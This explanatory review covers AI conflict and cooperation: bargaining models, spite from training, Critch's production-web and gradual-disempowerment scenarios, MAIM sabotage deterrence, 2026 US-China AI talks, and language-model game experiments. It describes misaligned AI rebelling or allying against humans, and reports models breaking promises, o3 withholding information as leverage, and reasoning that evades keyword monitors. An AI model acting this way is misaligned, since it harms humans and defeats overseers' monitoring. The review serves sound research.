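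The paper still defends a rule for keeping small clashes small. Suppose two systems each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, which is a modest loss. But each system's share falls three points below half for every point that both claim above half. If each claimed 60%, they would be left with 20% each, and at 70% nothing would remain.

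Another remedy is to refuse an excessive demand some of the time. If B has a 30% chance of refusing a demand for 70, A can expect only 49 from making it, slightly less than an equal split. This discourages A without committing B to fight every time. It works only if A knows B's policy before committing, and if A demands 70 anyway, they will still sometimes fight.

The systems could also agree on what to do if their commitments clash. Clifton suggests a series of fallbacks, in which the systems bargain again each time the previous round fails. But making a clash less damaging can encourage reckless demands. If two clashing demands led to 20 each instead of nothing, demanding 70 would be the better choice whenever the other side had more than a 1 in 3 chance of yielding, rather than more than 60%.

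Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are looking for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that SPIs could make conflict less harmful without giving either side more bargaining power. However, AI systems might not adopt SPIs, and could rule them out by making the wrong commitments early. DiGiovanni's later *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* sets out a plan for testing models for this.

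### When better commitment makes matters worse

The ability to make binding promises can avert a preventive war, as in the earlier example of a rising AI side that promised humans 0.4 of a later unit. But the same ability also makes threats believable.

Suppose system A can destroy 40 units of system B's resources by using up 10 of its own. If A can't commit to carrying out a threat to do this, B will ignore the threat because it knows A would gain nothing by attacking. If A can commit, it can demand 20 units and promise to attack if B refuses. If B is equally likely to comply or refuse, A gains 5 units on average and B loses 30, so together they are 25 worse off than if A could not commit.

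Perfect commitment and disclosure might prevent this, since A would know in advance whether B would refuse. Clifton is concerned about partial improvements, because a system that can bind itself but can't tell what its rival has done is in the same position as the two systems that both demanded 70. He therefore doubts that making AI systems better at committing would reduce conflict overall. Training them to be cautious about which commitments they make, and when, seems more promising.

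### Preferences that make fighting attractive

All of this assumes that the systems would rather not fight. Some might have conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite or a taste for risk, which shrink or eliminate the range of agreements that both sides prefer to fighting.

Spite can narrow the bargaining range. The two evenly matched systems, which would together lose 20 out of 100 in a war, would normally each accept any share above 40, so the range is 20 wide. If each counts every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit to itself, each needs at least 46.7, and the range is less than 7 wide. If each minded the other's gains as much as it valued its own, the range would disappear.

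If two AI systems are risk-seeking, there may be no fixed division of resources that both prefer to war. Suppose they dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 and give each an even chance of winning the remaining 80. If each system values a share by its square, so that a share twice as large is worth four times as much to it, then war is as good for each as a certain 56.6. No division of 100 can give both that much. Both would still prefer a fair lottery for the whole 100 to war, but only if each could trust the other to accept the result.

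*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) explains how training could produce spite without anyone intending it. The clearest route is to reward success relative to others. Suppose two agents are each on course to score 10, and either can give up 1 point to lower the other's score by 5. An agent that does this wins 9 to 5 if the developer keeps whichever agent scores higher, but only loses a point if the developer rewards each agent for its own score alone. An agent that has done well by harming rivals in many training tasks might come to value the harm itself.

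Spite can also win concessions. A system that would rather get nothing than accept 30% of what is in dispute will never yield to a demand for 70%, so a rival that knows this does best to yield. If two such systems meet, they will fight. AI systems might also pick up vengefulness from human examples, or take a useful habit too far, for instance by learning to punish any betrayal forever. If nobody betrayed such a system in training, it would never carry out the punishment, so training would never correct the habit.

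Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own results, removing some competitive games from training, and filtering out human examples that might teach spite. Developers would have to distinguish spite from justified punishment, because a system that never retaliated would be easy to exploit. Rivals might offer worse terms to a system they knew was less spiteful, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

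The evidence for these routes to spite comes mostly from evolutionary theory and studies of people. It is a good reason to avoid training methods that reward harm, especially when they are easy to avoid, but it doesn't show that advanced AI systems will be spiteful.

### Whether intent alignment would prevent these wars

Intent alignment is not enough to prevent war if the overseers want to fight. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* adds that AI systems might act on their overseers' quarrels too quickly for courts, elections or diplomacy to settle them.

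Clifton and colleagues ask whether aligned systems could start a war that none of their overseers would endorse on reflection. For this to happen, the systems would have to lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their overseers wanted from cooperation. Checking with the overseers would also have to fail to prevent the war.

The second condition is hard to meet, because an aligned system should normally ask its overseers before doing anything drastic. But by the time a crisis came, the overseers might already have approved a design that left the system unable to prove its intentions to rivals, or a bargaining policy whose dangers they hadn't understood. The system's own advice might have distorted their judgement. Or a disaster might have cut them off from the system.

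In the game with demands for 70, two companies could each approve a tough negotiating stance, believing the other would yield. Their systems would follow these instructions exactly, and both companies would get nothing.

Aligned AI assistants might solve many of these problems before they become urgent. Clifton and colleagues accept this and recommend giving low priority to questions that such assistants could answer later. They would focus on decisions that might be made before the assistants can help, such as an AI system's first binding commitments.

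The claim that intent alignment isn't necessary for avoiding conflict is more speculative. Even if developers fail to give an AI system the goals they want, they may be able to make it less inclined to fight. Suppose a developer trains two security systems side by side and keeps whichever one human overseers rate higher. Each system has a reason to sabotage the other, whether or not it is honest with the overseers. Ending the contest removes that reason, even if the developer still can't ensure that the systems are honest.

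This can help only if early training shapes a system's motives in a way that developers can predict, and those motives persist in its final goals. Macé and colleagues don't know whether either condition holds, and they aren't confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned system.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends making AI systems averse to risk. Suppose a misaligned system values *x* units of resources at 1 − e^(−*x*). Five units are worth 0.993 to it, and a hundred are worth almost exactly 1. Because these values are so close, its choice would depend mainly on whether humans were more likely to give it 5 units for cooperating than a rebellion was to win it 100. If it put these chances at 90% and 50%, it would cooperate. It would still rebel if it were almost certain of winning.

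These measures could reduce conflict without alignment, but they wouldn't necessarily save humanity, since two misaligned systems might settle their dispute peacefully and leave nothing for humans. Clifton and colleagues would still want to prevent a war between them, because some wars could have results worse than extinction, such as vast suffering.

### What AI wars and AI peace could do to humans

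Peace among AI systems can endanger humans. Suppose humans hold 40 units of resources and two AI systems hold 30 each. Neither system can defeat humans alone, but together they can. If the systems don't trust each other, each may prefer to stay on good terms with humans. Being able to inspect each other's code and make binding promises would prevent a war between them, but it would also let them form a lasting alliance to take the humans' 40 units and share them equally.

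Rivalry among AI systems could protect humans. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humans have about a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth will be aligned, and humans may also find allies among the rest.

Whether many AI systems survive depends on speed. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading system attacks as soon as it can, and wins if it can prepare the attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, a rival that is 15 days behind is ready on day 25 and survives, but one that is 25 days behind isn't ready until day 35 and loses. The model assumes that the systems can't avoid a fight by bargaining, though they might well be able to.

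The main danger in a world with many AI systems is that humans become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty" of a long war between those systems. Even systems with no hostility towards humans might use biological weapons against people who worked for a rival, destroy data centres in the middle of cities, or take over power supplies that people needed to live.

Systems that didn't care about humans would ignore this harm when deciding whether to fight, which would leave them less room for a deal. The two evenly matched systems can agree on any share between 40 and 60 because a war would leave them 20 worse off in total. If each also put a value of 15 on the people a war would kill, each would accept as little as 25, so they could agree on any share between 25 and 75.

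Humans could also be in danger if one of the systems cared about them, because its rival could threaten them to win concessions and might carry out the threat if bargaining failed. One proposal is to give the system that cares about humans a surrogate goal, which is a harmless extra goal for rivals to threaten instead.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with many AI systems than with one. Whether this is right depends on how likely a ruinous war is and how likely humans are to survive without one. Suppose humans would have a 10% chance of surviving with a single system and no chance of surviving a ruinous war. If they would have a 50% chance of surviving with many systems at peace, then many systems would be safer as long as the chance of war is below 80%. If they would have only a 15% chance, the chance of war would have to be below one third.

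## Written scenarios of automated economies and of wars over who gets AI first

A written scenario is a story about the future, detailed enough for readers to judge whether each step would really lead to the next. Unlike bargaining models, which fix the parties' goals and possible moves at the start, a scenario can follow companies and governments as they change. It can also describe a danger that nobody yet knows how to put into equations.

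A scenario can't show how likely the danger is. Detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to happen as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The danger could be more likely than that, because it may come about in other ways.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of one such story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Humanity dies out in all of them, although no single person or machine is responsible.

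The main version begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives. Mostly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities then start trading with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their human workers with machines, and the workers leave with generous pay-offs.

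People get plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that the companies are doing harm. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are also too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

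Critch calls the process behind this story a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the production web, competition to produce more keeps the process going. To show this, Critch changes the details of the story but keeps the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

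If Critch is right, shutting down or correcting one company would do little, because another would take its place. Governments would have to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies. But the variations only illustrate this claim and don't test it, because Critch wrote each one so that competitive pressure prevails.

Checking the steps can also reveal gaps. In a faster version, AI-run organisations build factories that each take about six hours to assemble and produce five more factories a day. If each factory covered a square kilometre, they would fill all the land on Earth in under two weeks, yet this phase lasts for months. Shortages of energy or materials could explain the delay, but they would then also determine how long humans had to respond.

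### Would aligned companies let this happen?

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano asked why the companies would stop serving their shareholders. A company whose AI systems did what its shareholders wanted could also automate everything and grow as fast as possible, while still spending the proceeds as they wished, including on water if they were running out. Christiano concluded that the story depends on an ordinary failure of alignment.

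He also doubted that companies would fall far behind if they spent something on people. He estimated that someone who reinvested 95% of their income, when the average was 99%, would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is closer to a third.)

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. An automated chief executive might at first check its decisions with the board. These checks slow the company down, so the board tells the system to check less often, even though the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but the boards never agree to do it. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment.

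Christiano is right about the story as written. In it, training has given the companies objectives that nobody understands, and Critch accepted that "misaligned" was a fair word for them. But in replying, Critch identified a cause of misalignment that better training might not remove, because boards could know how to keep their systems faithful and still choose not to.

How much this matters depends on how much oversight slows a company's growth. A company whose growth fell from 20% to 18% a year would still be 85% as large as an unsupervised rival after ten years, but one whose growth fell from 100% to 50% would be only 6% as large. Research that lets companies oversee AI with less loss of growth would therefore weaken the competitive pressure that worries Critch.

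Another commenter argued that governments would step in, because a few countries control most of the world's economy and weapons, and honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of those countries that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch still put the chance of extinction through a race of this kind at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. These are his personal estimates, and the stories are not evidence for them.

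In the production web, unlike in a war, nobody attacks anyone, and the companies make deals and keep them. The boards fail to reach an agreement that would suit them all, but better information about who would win a war wouldn't help them. Humans lose because the companies no longer need them, as in Mohseni's model of an independent AI. Humans also die in the faster version, even though the three organisations that build the factories avoid a war by dividing the Earth between them.

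The same competition could still lead to war. In the version with automated banks, governments could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they don't try. Christiano thought competition was most likely to cause harm through disputes over property in space, or through war between blocs that reinvested different shares of their income.

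### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument from companies to culture and government. They argue that humans could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any plan by AI systems to seize power.

Economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that gives companies a reason to make what those people need.

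Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A general strike would be a disaster for a government that gets 80% of its revenue from workers, but it would cost that government at most 5% of its revenue if AI companies came to provide the other 95%. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. An automated police force would also remove the risk of officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

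A remedy in one area could worsen problems in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money, while it would no longer depend on them. If it regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they saw and believed. Competition between countries also discourages states from keeping humans in charge of their defence, because a state that did so might fall behind one that didn't.

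Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay well off but lose their say, and a more severe one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

Christiano's objection is weaker here. Faithful AI systems might protect a company's shareholders, but they would do nothing for people who own no shares and whose work nobody needs. Those people would have to rely on the owners' goodwill or on any political power they still had.

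People might also fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops in both scenarios all make things worse, whereas in practice people form movements and change laws when a technology threatens them. Such resistance could stop the process or turn it into open conflict.

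Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. A war over AI could start similarly if a state attacked to stop a rival from building a system that would never have worked.

### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what a government might fear from a rival's superintelligence project. With superintelligence, the rival could speed up all its military research at once. It might learn to track nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an effective missile defence. It could then attack without fear of retaliation, a position often called a decisive strategic advantage. If the rival instead lost control of its AI, the result could be just as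 deadly for everyone else. A government might therefore want to stop the project whether or not it expected the project to succeed.

The leading state can't credibly promise not to abuse its future power. The same commitment problem could lead humans to attack AI systems that are gaining power.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models the other state's choice of whether to attack. Suppose that state would lose 20 from a war now and 100 from being dominated later. If war would reliably prevent domination, the state does better to attack when it thinks domination is more than 20% likely.

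The leader in AI can dominate others only if a decisive advantage is possible, the leader is on track to get it, and the leader is willing to use it. If a worried government puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 50%, each given the ones before, it thinks domination is 15% likely and keeps the peace. If rapid progress raises the first two to 80% each, the risk becomes 32% and the government attacks, although its view of the leader's intentions hasn't changed.

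Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of a war over who gets AI first. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely, and cite several studies that give reasons to doubt AI could prevent a nuclear power from retaliating. But a state's false belief that AI can do this could be enough to start a war.

### Is it worth racing?

Supporters of a race to AGI often assume payoffs like these from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Country A's payoff comes first.

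| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
| **A races** | 4 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country races whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the table omits much of the danger, because racing makes preventive war more likely and leaves less time for safety research. They add that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser.

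Suppose these dangers lower a country's payoff by 1.5 whenever it races. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If both race, each gets 0.5. A country now does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. As in the choice between limited and total war, the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against a rival who was certain to race, but they doubt that any country faces such a rival. They also point out that racing makes rivals more likely to race.

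### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can prevent a race by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. A state that expected its rivals to disable any bid for dominance would have no reason to make one. The rivals could respond in steps:

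- Espionage: spies read developers' messages and find out what they are building.
- Covert sabotage: hackers or insiders damage the training of a model without being noticed.
- Open cyberattacks: attackers disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
- Physical attacks: missiles or bombs destroy data centres or power stations.
- Wider hostilities: the attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

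Hendrycks and colleagues believe this deterrent already exists, because AI projects are hard to protect. No current defence can save an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

To keep the stand-off stable, they want states to tell each other which actions would provoke which responses. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services. AI inspectors might one day check a project and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing its secrets.

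Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think "carefully crafted" deterrence measures might help, but put more weight on cooperation. Patell and Guest criticise a later paper by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja because it asserts that states can't trust each other with superintelligence but doesn't consider how they might build that trust.

Secrecy is also a problem for the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because AI training often fails accidentally, which makes an attack hard to detect. But they also want every act of sabotage to be clear enough that nobody misreads it. A government might blame a rival for an accidental failure and retaliate, or it might not notice a real attack and so learn nothing about the danger of continuing.

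A rival might also have too little time to respond. Suppose the last stage of a project would normally take a year, and a rival needs six months to discover what is happening and prepare an attack. If AI made research ten times as fast, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider possible, that stage would take about five weeks. The rival would have to attack earlier, on weaker evidence. It might also attack a harmless project, because nobody knows what level of AI would give a state a decisive advantage.

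### The attack on China that never happened

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China could produce a bomb. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A powerful country can therefore fear a rival's rise, have the means to attack, and still choose to accept that rise.

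This is only limited reassurance about AI. China's bomb made China harder to attack, but the United States could still have retaliated if China attacked first. A decisive advantage in AI would, by definition, leave other states without an effective response, so they would have more to fear from waiting than the United States did.

An attack would also be more dangerous now because both countries have nuclear weapons. In 1964, China had none until its programme succeeded. The United States did bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons either.

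The targets also differ. A bomb programme depends on a few specialised plants, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model to other data centres in advance, so bombing the place where engineers trained it might achieve little. An attack before training had finished would do more damage, but the attacker would then know less about what the system could do.

### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest suggest that if the United States expected to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to avoid being attacked first, it could try to convince other countries that it would not use its power to threaten their survival. They don't claim this is the best strategy, only that it deserves comparison with the others.

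A public promise not to dominate the world would do little by itself. Suppose that, on the same scale, the damage to the United States' reputation from breaking the promise would be 20, and the value of world domination to an aggressive US government would be 100. That government would make the promise, wait, and then break it. Spending money to prove good intentions wouldn't help either, because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one by avoiding a preventive war, so it would be willing to spend at least as much. Other countries also have to worry that a peaceful government might become aggressive, or be voted out and replaced by an aggressive one.

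A more promising idea is to put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But AI might make the United States rich enough to afford losing them or strong enough to take them back.

The most ambitious option is to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest admit that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and that verification would be extremely hard. Rivals would have to be sure that the AI systems they know about can't or won't help with an attack, and that there are no secret systems. To check the known systems, inspectors would need access that developers might withhold to protect trade secrets, and anyone who has a model's weights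 can cheaply remove its training to refuse. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

Even a perfect inspection might not be enough, because a harmless system could help design a dangerous successor or invent something with military uses. Rules that prevented this might also block a lot of useful science.

These problems matter most if rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. In practice they would probably have doubts, so partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. In the example above, the worried government thought domination was 32% likely. If new laws and limited inspections reduced its estimate of American willingness to dominate from 50% to 30%, its estimate of the chance of domination would fall to 19%, just below the level at which it would attack.

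Restraint and deterrence could work together, since inspections would help both. But some signals could backfire. Patell and Guest note that announcing rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were close, which would raise the other two estimates.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned follow-up as the first US-China AI dialogue under the Trump administration.

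The two governments made their firmest commitments after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments announced plans to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

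Xi and Trump did not agree on how far to restrain AI. Xi argued that the two countries had more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. They still disagreed when they met again in Shenzhen in November, where Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

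US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting, and it is based on his spoken account. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

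Its scope is also unclear. Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" military actions. The narrower version would leave small clashes to machines, and one of those clashes could start a flash war.

Human involvement might not prevent such a war. In one of Critch's shorter stories, two countries build systems to detect attacks and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch then retells the story with people watching the screens, under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, and the malfunction has the same result. Petrov made a difference in 1983 because he doubted the warning. A pledge to keep humans involved would help only if they had the time and authority to question warnings as he did.

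An incident channel could help with accidents like these, because one government could warn the other that a system had failed. It would do much less to prevent a deliberate attack on an AI project, since a country can't prove over a phone line how close it is to a decisive advantage or what it would do with one.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American AI companies to keep their lead. The restrictions could slow China's progress, but they could also strengthen Chinese fears that the United States is seeking a decisive advantage. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

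## Experiments with language models in bargaining and security games

Researchers can use language models to test how changing one condition affects the outcome of a game. They describe the game in a prompt, have models play it many times, then add a player, a deadline or a way to send messages and see what changes. This kind of comparison is rarely possible with real crises, which seldom recur with only one condition changed, so it is hard to tell from history whether better communication would have prevented a particular war.

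### A security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes to protect itself make others less safe, so parties that would all prefer peace may end up fighting. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduces this to a choice between attacking and doing nothing. The outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking a peaceful opponent the best and doing nothing while the other side attacks the worst, but the game continues until someone attacks or ten periods have passed. In the basic version, the agents don't know how many periods there will be.

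OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played the basic game 20 times. Each model also played 20 games with three agents instead of two, 20 in which the agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, and 20 in which they could send public messages.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in period 1 | Share of agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
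| Basic game | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 49% |
| Three agents | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 | 62% |
| Known end | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 83% |
| Public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 26% |

As theory predicts, a known end made war more likely. Each agent expects an attack in the last period and so has reason to attack earlier. Gemini wrote out this argument step by step. Sonnet kept the peace in all 20 basic games but went to war in all 20 games with a known end. An AI system might likewise have reason to attack early if it could foresee its last trade with humans.

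Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because a single attack is enough to start a war. But the agents also became more willing to attack, as the last column shows.

The result for messages is harder to interpret. Agents could read a message only in the period after another agent sent it, yet nearly all the wars began in period 1, so the content of the messages can't explain why first-period wars fell from 51 to 33. The prospect of talking later may have made agents more patient, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have suggested cooperation. Only wars in which both sides attacked became rarer, falling from 27 in the basic game to 7 with messages. Wars with a single attacker went from 25 to 27.

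The 65% figure is weak evidence of how often AI systems would fight in reality. The prompt ranked the outcomes but gave them no values, so it did not specify whether a long peace was worth more than one successful attack. GPT-5 usually attacked to rule out the worst outcome, and 96.3% of its games across the four versions ended in war. Sonnet tended to treat lasting cooperation as worth the risk, and 32.5% of its games ended in war.

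A developer's models may also behave differently from one game to another. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative in earlier experiments with abstract games, even against hostile opponents who exploited them.

### Promises that nobody enforces

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models would keep public promises when breaking them carried no penalty. The models played six one-round games in groups of three to five. In each prompt, the researchers told a model what it and the other players had promised to do, then asked what it would actually do. They asked five times and used the most common answer.

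In one game, three players have 5 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the players split it equally. If all three promise to put in everything and keep their word, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one breaks the promise and keeps its 5 tokens, it ends up with 10 and the others get 5 each.

Across all the games, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Some of these promises were foolish, and nobody would want them kept. In another game, players choose whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go. If every player has promised to go, one that stays away benefits without harming anyone.

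Models took 72.9% of their chances to gain without harming the group and 38.4% of their chances to gain at its expense. These rates differed greatly between models. In the game with tokens, GPT-5 broke its promise in 83% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42% to 49%, depending on the size of the group, and the small model Qwen3-30B in none.

The prompts told the models to maximise their own payout, and a player that cares only about its payout has no reason to keep a promise in a single round. The models kept their promises more often than this theory predicts, but not often enough for a rival to rely on them. The researchers chose the promises rather than letting the models make their own. They expect models to break their own promises too, but didn't test this.

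Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 grade the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. A monitor that searched a model's reasoning for words such as "lie" or "betray" would miss these cases. The researchers asked the models only for brief reasoning, however, so a model could have noticed the promise without mentioning it.

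### Help that costs nothing

In the games described so far, agents can gain by harming others. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that incentive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model spend 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. An agent that shares a piece keeps its own copy and loses nothing. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs and shares whatever others request completes about 204 tasks.

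The researchers ran the game five times with each of eight models. The models' average results ranged from 6% to 79% of the program's total. OpenAI's o3 averaged 17%, while o3-mini, a weaker model, averaged 50%.

The other results don't support a rule that more capable models cooperate less, although that comparison suggests one. Among the eight models, general capability had no clear relationship with performance (the correlation was 0.16), and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models, did best.

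Models might do poorly because they were unwilling to share or because they failed to ask for the right things, so Yadav and colleagues automated first the requests and then the responses. When software made all the requests, o3 reached 15%, o3-mini 17% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. When software answered all the requests, o3 reached 95% and o3-mini 92%. The two OpenAI models could therefore do the tasks, but did badly when the result depended on their sharing.

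In the ordinary game, o3-mini had answered 95% of requests, so this result may reflect a change in its behaviour caused by the large number of automatic requests, rather than unwillingness.

The case against o3 is stronger because its private notes also support it. In 39% of them, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained almost nothing like this.

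Small changes increased the agents' output. Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of a task's value, almost tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Telling agents the best policy (ask for what you need, share on request, submit at once) raised o3's output by 83%.

Here o3 treated a shared task as a negotiation, which suggests that AI systems could get into disputes even when their instructions give them the same goal. Its behavior isn't evidence of spite, because it didn't give anything up to harm the others.

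### Rules that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the incentive to harm others but changed other rules of the games. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning. Each model had to maximise its own points in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a shared pool like the one above, a game of trust between an investor and a partner who can keep the proceeds, and a pricing game in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. The models played every combination of opponents three times and made more than 50,000 decisions.

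The results below are on a scale where 0% means everyone gets the payoff from mutual defection and 100% means everyone gets the payoff from full cooperation.

| Added rule | How it works | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, and players see their new partner's record | 23% to 32% |
| Repetition | The same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
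| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose for them, and know its plan in advance | 70% |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma in the same way as court-ordered damages. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If a contract requires a lone defector to pay its victim 2, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

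Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can sustain full cooperation among rational players if repeated games are likely enough to continue and records of past behaviour go back far enough. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't show which equilibrium real players will reach. Reputation did worst in practice, partly because the models misused the records. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

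The researchers also simulated a population in which the models that scored well gradually replaced those that scored badly. With no added rule, the average result fell to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%. So whether competition destroys cooperation, as it does in the production web, depends on whether the rules reward cooperation.

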